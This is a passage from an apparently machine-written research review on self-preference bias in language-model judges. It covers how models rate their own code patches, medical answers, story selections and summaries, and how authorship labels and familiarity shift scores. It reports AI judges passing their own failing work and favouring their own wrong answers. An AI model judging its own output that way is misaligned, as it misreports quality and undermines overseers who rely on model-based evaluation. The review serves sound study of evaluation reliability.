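A judge that solves the problem again and compares the results will tend to accept its own answers, right or wrong. On average, judges' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong, so Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference cannot fully explain the effect. That conclusion depends heavily on Gemma-4, which accounts for more than half of the average difference. When they expressed the difference as an odds ratio, it was below 1 for four of the six judges, and no single judge showed a significant difference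 after correction for multiple tests. They also say their main result does not identify a mechanism, and they mention answer style as another possible explanation.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern outside medicine, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models of the same family. Acceptance also rose with the similarity between the judging model's solutions and those of the model it judged. Because that analysis excluded cases in which a model judged itself, authorship cannot explain the trend, which fits shared blind spots and perhaps familiarity.

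In Lu and colleagues' study, models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own wrong answers. Motivated commitment might lead us to expect this, if better models use their extra ability to defend their conclusions. But better models may also leave errors that are harder to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. The same model has already missed any errors that remain after this checking, and Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check therefore has less to catch.

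A model can seem lenient toward its own work when its errors are hard to detect. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own answers than in other models' answers. GPT-5 also had its lowest detection rate on Gemini's answers, which suggests that Gemini's errors were harder to detect.

### Why the tasks give different results

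The three main studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because each held something different fixed.

| Task | What stayed the same | What changed | Did the judge have a record of writing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a code patch | Judge and patch | Place in the conversation | Only when the patch was in its own turn |
| Accepting a verified fix | Draft and fix | Judge and conversation | Authors did, fresh models did not |
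| Verifying a medical answer | Judge and question | Author of the answer | No |

The code study gives the best evidence that a model's history of producing a text affects its judgment of that text, because only this study compares judgments with and without the history. The medical study shows that checks in a fresh context can also fail if the reviewer makes the same mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) is about producing and reviewing work in separate sessions, which could remove the history but not a weakness shared by the producer and reviewer.

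The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. To rate a patch, it must look for a fault that nobody has pointed out and then turn its overall impression into a number, so even slight leniency can change the rating. A model given a concrete fix doesn't have to search, because the fix identifies the passage in question and shows an alternative to accept or reject. The fix may also come as a suggestion from a user, which a model trained to be helpful will tend to accept. A model verifying a medical answer has neither a flagged passage nor a proposed alternative, and often has to solve the problem again.

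The two tasks also differ in what an author would have to give up. Correcting a missing capital letter leaves the content of the draft intact, whereas a model that gives its own patch a low rating concedes that its solution fails. If motivated commitment were at work, we would expect a larger effect for the patch. But we would also expect this difference if models overlook faults more easily than they reject corrections, whoever wrote the work.

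A combined experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could ask a model to rate its own failing patches and then offer it fixes that pass the tests, both in the turn right after it wrote each patch and in a fresh context. If the model rated the patches higher right after writing them but accepted fixes equally often in both settings, having written the patch would be affecting its search for errors, with no sign that it resists correction. The experiment would also need plausible but harmful edits as controls.

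### What could explain the code result

In the code study, GPT-5 did not rate its own patches noticeably more favourably than Claude Sonnet 4 rated them when both read them in a fresh context. Self-recognition is still a possible explanation, but its effect would have to depend on context. The result is also evidence against the idea that familiar text is enough to make a model more lenient.

Models are poor at recognising their own code when asked directly. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to short programming tasks, one at a time, and asked whether they had written each one. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a model's own solutions and other models', was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The models did better in some tests where they had to pick their own solution from a pair, but most of them tended to claim the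 longer one. GPT-5 picked out its own solution 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. Patches to large projects may carry more clues to authorship than these short solutions.

A model may respond differently to its own text even if it can't identify that text as its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. The chat version of Llama-3.1-70B read answers that it and four other models had written to 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and placing text in the assistant's turn lowered it further. The version without chat training treated its own text and other text almost alike. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the first stage of chat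 training produced lower entropy on the model's own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn.

The same combination, the model's own text in its own turn, raised ratings in the code study. If a model continues with lower entropy from text it would itself have written, the pull towards consistency could be stronger for its own patches, though lower entropy does not by itself mean a more favourable judgment. G. and Lindsey trace part of the entropy effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was. A model could use that signal without representing itself as the author or having a position to protect.

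A model's earlier judgments can also influence how it judges other items. *AMEL* (2026) reports that when a model judges many items in one conversation, including in code review, its verdicts drift towards the general tone of its earlier ones. Five earlier turns had as much effect as 50, and the drift was about twice as large on items about which the model was uncertain. This drift does not require commitment, because a model has no position to defend on an item it has not yet judged. A similar effect could make a model less likely to give its own patch a low rating, since offering the patch without reservations implies that it works, even though the model has not given a verdict.

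The model may also be treating authorship as evidence of quality, an explanation that requires no motive and applies to any authorship swap. A patch's appearance in the model's own turn is stronger evidence that the model wrote it than a user's statement in a fresh context. If the model expects its own work to be sound, that expectation would therefore raise its ratings more when the patch appears in its own turn.

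Motivated commitment could also explain the inflated ratings. To distinguish it from continuation consistency, an experimenter could ask a model to write the patch that a fictional inexperienced programmer would submit, then ask it to review the patch in the next turn without the persona. The model would have written the patch in its own turn, but would not have offered it as its own answer. If the ratings were still inflated, commitment to an answer would not be needed to explain them. If the inflation disappeared, commitment would become more plausible, but the ratings might also have dropped because the request gave the model a reason to expect mistakes. A control could ask for a fictional expert's patch instead.

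## Changing only the stated author

The simplest authorship swap leaves the text in the user's message and changes only a few words about who wrote it. Any resulting difference therefore can't be explained by chat role or by a record of the model writing the text. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch changed its ratings much less than placing the patch in the model's own turn. In tasks other than code rating, such statements have had larger effects, and sometimes opposite ones.

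### Story ideas judged without labels

In Chae and colleagues' story task, the ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections from the shared pool of story elements. Although the selections contained none of the models' own prose, a simple classifier correctly identified the model that made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the blind stage, each judge scored all 300 selections three times without knowing who had made them. The criteria were originality, coherence, how much the items depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The difference was statistically significant for Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B scored their own selections significantly lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points.

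These differences mix bias with quality. Nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may have been right to do the same. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model:

score = baseline + b × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge's severity + selecting model's quality + quality of the selection

The coefficient b is the extra credit a judge gives its own work after these adjustments. It was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every criterion, at least 81% of each of these two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. A judge that gives almost everything the same score will seem generous to its own selections if other judges rate those selections poorly. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let b differ between them, the average was still 0.18 but no longer distinguishable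 from zero (95% interval −0.08 to +0.44).

The evidence supports only the claim that the judges had no reliable preference on average, not Chae and colleagues' conclusion that self-preference disappears under these controls. The interval includes an average effect as large as the label effect they found later. The judges also varied widely in b (standard deviation 0.41), so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

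### "Your own" and "another language model"

In the labelled stage, the prompt began with a label identifying who had made the selection. The self-label described it as "your own selection" from the pool, "made earlier as most useful" for writing a story. The 0.43-point difference between the two labels is an average over all four criteria. The difference was larger for how much the items depended on one another (0.57) and originality (0.53) than for whether the story was worth telling (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

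Chae and colleagues compared the labelled scores with those from the blind stage to see whether judges raised scores for "own" work or lowered them for "other" work. The last column of the table gives the difference between scores under the two labels, calculated before rounding.

| Judge | Change under "your own" | Change under "another language model" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
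| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges significantly raised scores under one label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" work, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. On average, scores rose by 0.15 points under "your own" and fell by 0.28 under "another language model", so about two thirds of the label effect came from marking down work attributed to other models. Motivated commitment does not predict that a judge will mark down a selection it has no stake in.

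The comparison with the blind stage is imperfect because the blind prompt had no opening sentence about where the selection came from. Llama's results suggest that adding this sentence may have lowered some scores regardless of which author was named. A better baseline would be a prompt with an opening sentence that mentions only that someone had made the selection earlier.

A judge's behaviour in the blind stage also did not predict how it would respond to the label. Of all the judges, Qwen3.6-35B had scored its own selections lowest relative to other models' selections, yet the label changed its scores the most.

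### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with research proposals. Each of the ten models wrote three proposals on each of three topics, and a model that was not among the judges rewrote all 90 in a uniform style. The judges then scored them from 1 to 10. Compared with the label "another language model", the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It had no significant effect on expected effectiveness, and it lowered feasibility by 0.12. As in the story task, neither the actual author nor its interaction with the label made a detectable difference.

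The drop in feasibility is hard to reconcile with general leniency or with a judge defending its proposal. A judge that finds an idea more novel may also expect it to be harder to carry out, but Chae and colleagues did not test this. The drop could also be due to chance, since its p-value of 0.016 would not be significant after a strict correction for testing five scores.

### Labels that name a model

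Chae and colleagues avoided model names because a name also carries a reputation. If Claude favours text labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself or a model it considers good. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations (2025)* shows that labels can greatly change scores. Claude's text had a preference score of 60% under its true label but 18.48% when labelled as Gemini's.

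Names also have inconsistent effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to rate the writing in four documents he had written, changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude.md". When the filename named the model's own family instead of a rival, the average score changed by +0.05 points out of 10 for Gemini 4 Argon, −0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol and −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

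Those averages are small, but the effect differed greatly between documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under rivals' names, but scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower. Each combination of judge, document and label had 152 ratings, so chance variation between ratings does not explain the contrast. However, four documents are too few to say what is typical.

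In a second study, Popov used 90 texts written by models. When a text came from the judge's own model family, labelling it with that family's name instead of a rival's raised the score Gemini gave by 0.16 points, and the scores the other two judges gave by only 0.02. The effect of the label also depended on how the text reached the model. In a small check on the exam answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a score 0.69 points higher in the original set-up when the answer was labelled "Claude" than when it had no name. The effect was almost zero when Popov supplied the same text through a different Claude set-up, and −0.28 when he uploaded a file.

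An informal code-review experiment found similarly inconsistent effects. The researcher changed only a tag saying who had submitted a short Python program. Each program had a correct version and a version with a planted bug, differing by one edit. The reviewers, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, chose between merging the code and testing it first. According to the prompt, testing would take three minutes and merging a bug would waste two hours. The tags included the reviewer's own name, other models' names and invented names, and a control condition had none. When asked afterwards who had submitted the code, the reviewers answered correctly 99.8% of the time, so they had read the tag.

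Among model families, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was most likely to merge code under OpenAI names, but any family's name made it less likely to merge than no name did. Qwen3.6-27B was least likely to merge code under its own family's names. With English instructions, its probability of merging was 5.6 percentage points lower under Qwen names than under those of other models it recognised. Compared with no name, the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised the probability by 18.9 points, and an invented name raised it by 7.7 points. With Polish instructions, an invented name lowered it by 2.1 points. The experiment used only 63 programs, most of them checked by another model, and the reviewers ran without a reasoning phase. Still, the results suggest that a real model's name should be compared with an invented name as well as with no name.

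### Debate with and without identities

In debate, labels can make a model less attached to its own answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of a model answer a question, showed each copy its own answer and one other copy's, and asked for an updated answer. When the two answers differed, they measured how often the model switched to the other copy's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy):

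gap = conformity − obstinacy

identity bias = gap with identities shown − gap with identities hidden

The subtraction is meant to separate the effect of identity from the effect of the model's beliefs. In Choi and colleagues' theory, a model has some evidence for each answer, adds a weight for each opinion it reads, and picks an answer with probability proportional to its total. Suppose, with invented figures, that it starts with 3 units of evidence for its own answer and 2 for the other copy's. If it gives its own opinion a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of 3, the totals are 4 and 5, and it switches 56% of the time. If hiding the identities makes both weights 2, the totals are 5 and 4, and it switches 44% of the time.

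Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, showing identities moved the model towards the other copy's answer. The largest effect was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. It switched in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own answer in 19.2% when identities were shown, compared with 51.2% and 48.8% when they were hidden.

The two exceptions, both for Mistral-7B, are weak evidence of attachment to its own answers. With identical copies and hidden identities, the theory predicts an average gap of zero, but the measured gaps ranged from −0.157 to +0.111. Mistral's identity biases, −0.145 and −0.015, are no larger than these departures from zero, while eleven of the 18 positive values are larger.

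Showing identities also made Qwen2.5-32B more likely to abandon correct answers. When Choi and colleagues hid the identities on the medical questions, the model switched from a right answer to another copy's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a right one only 14.9% less often.

However, hiding identities changed more than the labels. The standard prompt gave the model's answer first, under "This was your most recent opinion", then the other copy's answer, then an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" and update the response. The anonymous prompt listed both answers as agents' opinions in random order. Some of the effect may therefore come from the order, or from the instruction, which in the standard prompt seems to concern only the other copy's answer. To isolate the label, the researchers could have kept the standard layout and swapped the two answers in half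 the trials, so that the other copy's answer appeared as the model's own opinion.

### Why the same kind of label has different effects

Part of the apparent conflict between the results for story ideas and code comes from their different rating scales. The 0.43-point difference for story ideas is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, while the 0.20-point effect on research proposals is about 2% of its range. For code, scores under different author statements typically differed by no more than half a point, or 5% of the range. An effect as large as the one on proposals would fall within that limit, so only the story result is clearly larger.

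Some of the remaining difference may arise because some tasks have no right answer. A judge has no test for whether a set of story ideas deserves a 4 or a 5, so a weak cue can decide the score, whereas an insecure line of code is visible in the patch. Chae and colleagues say they have not tested tasks with verifiable answers. But the debate questions had right answers, and the identities still had large effects, at least when combined with the change of layout. The effect may instead depend on how uncertain the model is, since debaters who disagree are often answering questions they find hard. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied uncertainty while keeping the task fixed.

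The wording could also matter. The story label presented the items as the ones the judge had chosen as most useful, which is a reason to expect them to be good. A bare statement that the judge wrote an insecure patch contains no such endorsement. Researchers could test this by telling the judge that it had picked the items at random. If the label still raised the score, the endorsement would not be needed to explain the effect.

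The label's effect may also depend on whether the model believes it. Any model could have picked 20 sentences from a list, but a model that expects its code to be safe may doubt that it wrote an insecure patch. Having no record of the work cannot by itself explain the difference, because the story judges had no record either. Researchers could ask the models how likely it is that they produced the work, then check whether the label has more effect when the models find it plausible.

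The two studies also had no models in common. The code study used models from 2024 and 2025, and the story study mainly used models from 2026, so newer models may simply respond more to such labels.

### A choice the model only believes it made

Half of the ratings in Chae and colleagues' labelled stage were of selections that the judge had not made. Calling these "your own" raised their scores as much as it did for the judge's real selections. The judge could not have been defending an actual choice in these cases, but it could have been defending one it believed it had made, just as a person might defend a decision they don't remember after being told it was theirs.

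The result therefore fits motivated commitment only if believing it is the author is enough to make a model committed. It fits equally well if the judge treats its own supposed approval as evidence of quality, or has learned to associate the phrase "your own" with favourable comments. To separate commitment from the use of approval as evidence, an experimenter could tell the judge that an equally capable model had endorsed the selection. If that raised the score as much as "your own" did, commitment would not be needed to explain the increase.

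### Stated authorship and error detection

None of these scoring tasks measures how well a model detects errors. The test of author statements on code used only insecure patches. The author-tag experiment included both correct and buggy programs but averaged its results over the two, so it does not show whether an author tag made the reviewer worse at telling them apart.

Changing the stated author does not always affect error detection. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two models review them with the authors' identities hidden, with prestigious affiliations, or with obscure invented ones. Compared with hidden identities, the odds of detecting an error were 1.09 times as high for prestigious authors and 1.04 times as high for obscure ones, and neither difference was significant. A short instruction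 to check claims against the results and figures had a much larger effect, raising detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Prestige therefore had little effect on these two models, but the authors were always other people, so the study did not test the effect of telling a model "you wrote this".

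## Self-preference when models judge competing answers

Developers often use language models to compare answers, for instance to rank other models or select training examples. In pairwise judging, the judge model is given a question with two answers and picks the better one. To study self-preference, researchers use pairs in which the judge wrote one of the answers. The prompt usually doesn't say who wrote either answer, and the judge works in a fresh context.

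The two answers differ in accuracy, length, style and position as well as authorship, unlike the texts in an authorship swap. A judge that picks its own answer 70% of the time may be favouring itself, or it may have written the better answer in 70% of cases. It may also apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. For example, a model trained to value brevity will write short summaries and prefer them when it judges, whoever wrote them.

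### Recognising a text and preferring it

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. Reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

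For any two of the models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%. If both judged by the same standard and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own only 30% of the time. Each model therefore chose its own summaries more often than the other model chose them, but different standards alone would be enough to explain this.

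GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, self-preference increased roughly in line with self-recognition, including on the collection not used for training. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training, so better summaries do not explain the increase in self-preference.

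Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Both questions asked the model to choose between two summaries, so a model trained to choose its own for one question may have done the same for the other. Their controls do not rule this out. They trained other versions to choose by length, number of vowels or readability, to always give the same answer, or to answer at random, and the scores of these versions fell on the same line. But a model that has learned to pick the longer summary may do so for both questions, which would make its two scores agree even though its training had nothing to do with authorship.

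The researchers also ran a small authorship swap, labelling each summary with its source and then reversing the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Reversing the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

Later evidence on whether models can recognise their own output is mixed. Barkhordar and Thapa found that models were close to chance at recognising their own short programs. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues showed six frontier models stories they had written, in which a model had altered one part, and asked them to identify that part. The models did better than chance, but accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the story and which had edited it. A model could also notice a change of style without recognising the rest of the story as its own. To show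 self-recognition, the models would have to do better on their own stories than on equally distinctive stories by others.

### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the text before it)

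A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Text with lower perplexity is more familiar to the model.

The researchers used conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

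To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how much their perplexities differed. Within these groups, four of six open models chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The researchers concluded that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it.

The explanation could not be tested on GPT-4, which had by far the strongest bias, because its perplexities were unavailable. The models that could be tested had little self-preference. Of the four that fit the explanation, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown a significant amount. Low perplexity may also be a sign of agreement, because a model tends to give high probability to an answer it would give itself.

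Familiarity also explains only part of how judges choose. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity, which account for 9–16% of the variation in preference. Judges still preferred English answers to Chinese ones when perplexity was equal. Neither answer was the judge's own, so this result does not test self-preference.

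### Legitimate and illegitimate self-preference

A judge that votes for its own answer may be right to do so. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use an independent standard, which they call an oracle, to decide which answer is better. The oracle may be an answer key, a set of software tests or other language models. Legitimate self-preference (L) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better. Illegitimate self-preference (I) is the same probability when the other answer is better. If the judge's answer is better on a share *a* of the questions, its overall bias is:

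bias = (1 − a) × I − a × (1 − L)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge's answer is better on 60% of questions, and that the judge votes for its own answer on 90% of those questions and 40% of the rest. Wrong votes for itself add 16 percentage points to its total and wrong votes against itself subtract 6, so the overall bias is 10 points. This understates the wrong votes for itself because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

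Even the unearned votes need not show favouritism, because a judge is often unsure on the questions it answered badly. Roytburg and colleagues therefore add an evaluator-quality baseline. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer and find another model whose answer also lost to that reference. The judge then compares this replacement answer with the same reference:

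surplus = probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for the other model's losing answer

The table gives five of their results. The middle column is the original rate minus the surplus.

| Judge and task | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 points |
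| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

Scout's measured bias falls from 35.3% to 6.5 points because Scout was almost as likely to vote for other models' wrong answers as for its own. Gemma's bias falls only from 43.5% to 22.9 points because Gemma voted for its own losing answers about twice as often as for other models'.

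### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues explain their main figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they say that about half of the earlier results remain statistically significant and cover 89.6% of the self-preference. In the body of the paper, they attribute 89.6% to the evaluator's uncertainty and leave 10.4% for self-preference. Their table supports the second explanation. For each judge and task, it gives the percentage by which the surplus falls below the original rate, such as 81.6% for Scout and 47.4% for Gemma. The baseline therefore removes an average of 89.6% across the 50 results outside news summarisation.

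That average gives extra weight to judges that were harder on their own answers, because a negative surplus counts as a reduction of more than 100%. This makes little difference here, since the average original rate over the same 50 results is 38.8% and the average surplus is 4.8 points, a reduction of 88%. A significant surplus remains in 28 of all 54 results.

The baseline removes more than the effect of uncertainty. If most models fall for the same trick question, a judge may vote confidently for a wrong answer, whichever model gave it. Roytburg and colleagues also found that the entropy of judges' votes was closely correlated between comparisons involving their own answers and those involving the replacements. But entropy measures how decided a judge is, not which answer it favours. If a judge had an 80% chance of choosing its own answer in one comparison and a 20% chance of choosing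 the replacement in the other, the entropy would be the same in both.

The surplus tends to grow with model size. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, it rose from 2.8 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points for the one with 72 billion. If limited capability were the only cause, we would not expect better models to show a larger bias. But stronger models may also write more convincing wrong answers, and many of the replacement answers came from weaker models.

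Roytburg and colleagues report two relevant checks in an appendix. When they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy as replacements, just one of 11 judges, Qwen2.5-72B, had a surplus more than two standard errors above zero. When they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, three large judges still had surpluses of 8 to 13 points. A judge's failure to recognize the final answer as wrong cannot explain those surpluses, because both texts gave that answer. However, some of the appendix figures are inconsistent with the main table, and neither check matched models on both accuracy and wrong answers.

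On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own losing summaries than for other models', which seems to contradict Panickssery and colleagues' findings. But this is weak evidence that the models are biased against their own work. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's, since the oracle established only that they were worse than the reference.

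Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, control for quality more directly. Two models score each answer, and pairs whose average scores differ by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale count as equal. The researchers compare how often a judge chooses its own answer in these pairs with a baseline from pairs that exclude its answers. They report that more capable models were often no less biased and sometimes more biased. But a judge's standards may differ from those of the two scoring models, so it may consider one answer better even when they rate both equally.

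### Self-preference on checkable criteria

Judges may prefer different answers overall because their tastes differ, but whether a program passes a test is not a matter of taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge one criterion at a time, answering yes or no. The programming part covered 5,685 tests for 177 problems. In another part, the criteria were simple instructions that software could check, such as not using commas.

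Their measure uses only criteria that an output really failed:

ratio = share of the judge's own failures marked as passes ÷ average share for unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means the judge treats both alike. On the programming tests, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1.

| Judge | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
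| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 almost never passed unrelated models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick has a lower ratio than Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its gap in percentage points is larger. On the simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and Pombal and colleagues count just two as statistically significant.

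GPT-5 was also one of the best models at programming, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, one at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. On these tests, the ratios ranged from 5.5 to 12.3, so test difficulty explains some but not all of the effect. However, each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, and two programs can fail the same test because of errors that are not equally easy to find.

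A shared blind spot could explain much of what remains, as with the medical answers in Jin and colleagues' study. The results for related models also suggest that a judge need not have written an answer to be lenient towards it. Gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 8.95 for failures by GPT-5, another OpenAI model, compared with 5.97 for its own. GPT-5's errors may have been subtler, but a judge protecting its own position has no obvious reason to be more lenient towards them than towards its own.

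These counts also leave out the criteria that the outputs met, so they cannot separate sensitivity from threshold.

### Matching on familiarity and splitting by recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested both older explanations with nine open models. To test familiarity, they ranked outputs by perplexity under each judge and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. Only the lowest quarter is informative, because few of a judge's own outputs fall in the others. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, then split the judge's own outputs by its answer. They also included medical conversations, with the verdicts of five models as the standard.

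| Criteria | Ratio in the most familiar quarter | Ratio when the judge recognised its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tests | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Simple instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On the programming tests, self-preference remained among the most familiar quarter of outputs (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), which is evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation. But a quarter is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may still have been the most familiar ones in it. Very little self-preference remained on the medical conversations, and none remained on the simple instructions.

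Judges were more lenient towards failures in programs they claimed as their own, and stricter towards failures in programs they had written but did not claim. If familiarity or shared blind spots were the only causes, we would not expect judges to be stricter towards their own unclaimed work than towards other models' work. On the simple instructions, the ratios for claimed and unclaimed work were close and their intervals overlapped.

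However, Wang and colleagues' results on coding work suggest that a judge's assessment of a program may influence whether it labels the program as its own. If a judge is more likely to do so when it wrongly predicts that the program will pass, leniency and recognition will be correlated even if recognition does not cause leniency. The pooled figures may also reflect differences between judges, since some models label programs as their own far more readily than others.

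Researchers could check this with programs that other models wrote but the judge wrongly claims as its own. If the judge were as lenient towards these as towards programs it did write, that would show that the leniency doesn't require actual authorship. It would not show whether the claim or the favourable opinion came first. To find out, researchers would have to change how recognisable a program is without changing whether it works.

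### Disguising authorship

According to Roytburg and colleagues, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing an answer would remove self-preference by disrupting surface clues to authorship. The material included multiple-choice questions with an answer key, based on long texts. Such edits can change the wording of an explanation while keeping the chosen answer the same.

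Such an experiment also needs the evaluator-quality baseline. In Roytburg and colleagues' version of the reading-comprehension test, only one of the three judges, Scout, had a positive surplus. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chose their own wrong answers about 30% and 34% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. If a paraphrase lowered the rate for a judge's own wrong answers, researchers would have to check whether it lowered the rate for other models' wrong answers just as much, because it might have made every wrong answer less convincing.

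Paraphrasing hides the author, but it also usually raises the perplexity of the judge's own text. Self-preference could therefore fall because the text is less familiar, even if the judge still recognizes it as its own. A judge that paraphrases the answers itself may also bring both texts closer to its own style. If self-preference persists when authorship is thoroughly disguised, that would suggest the judge is responding to the answer's content, perhaps by repeating its original mistake or applying the standards by which it first chose that answer.

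### Recognition as a route or a separate cause

When a model judges answers in a fresh context with no author named, it can defend its earlier position as its own only if it recognises the text. Commitment could therefore work through recognition. Recognition could also cause favouritism without commitment, if the model has learned to associate its own style with good answers. Both explanations predict more self-preference when recognition improves and less when the text is successfully disguised, so neither the retraining results nor the split by recognition distinguishes them.

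An experiment could separate a model's preference for its own wording from its preference for the position it has taken by varying wording and position independently. The researchers would choose questions on which the model rates two answers equally, then have it pick one and keep that choice in the conversation. In separate conversations, the same model would write one argument for each answer, and another model would paraphrase both so that the first could no longer recognise its own writing. The first model would then rate the two originals and the two paraphrases in the conversation where it had made its choice.

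| Argument | Favouritism towards recognised text | Commitment to the chosen answer | Commitment that needs recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own wording, chosen answer | Favoured | Favoured | Favoured |
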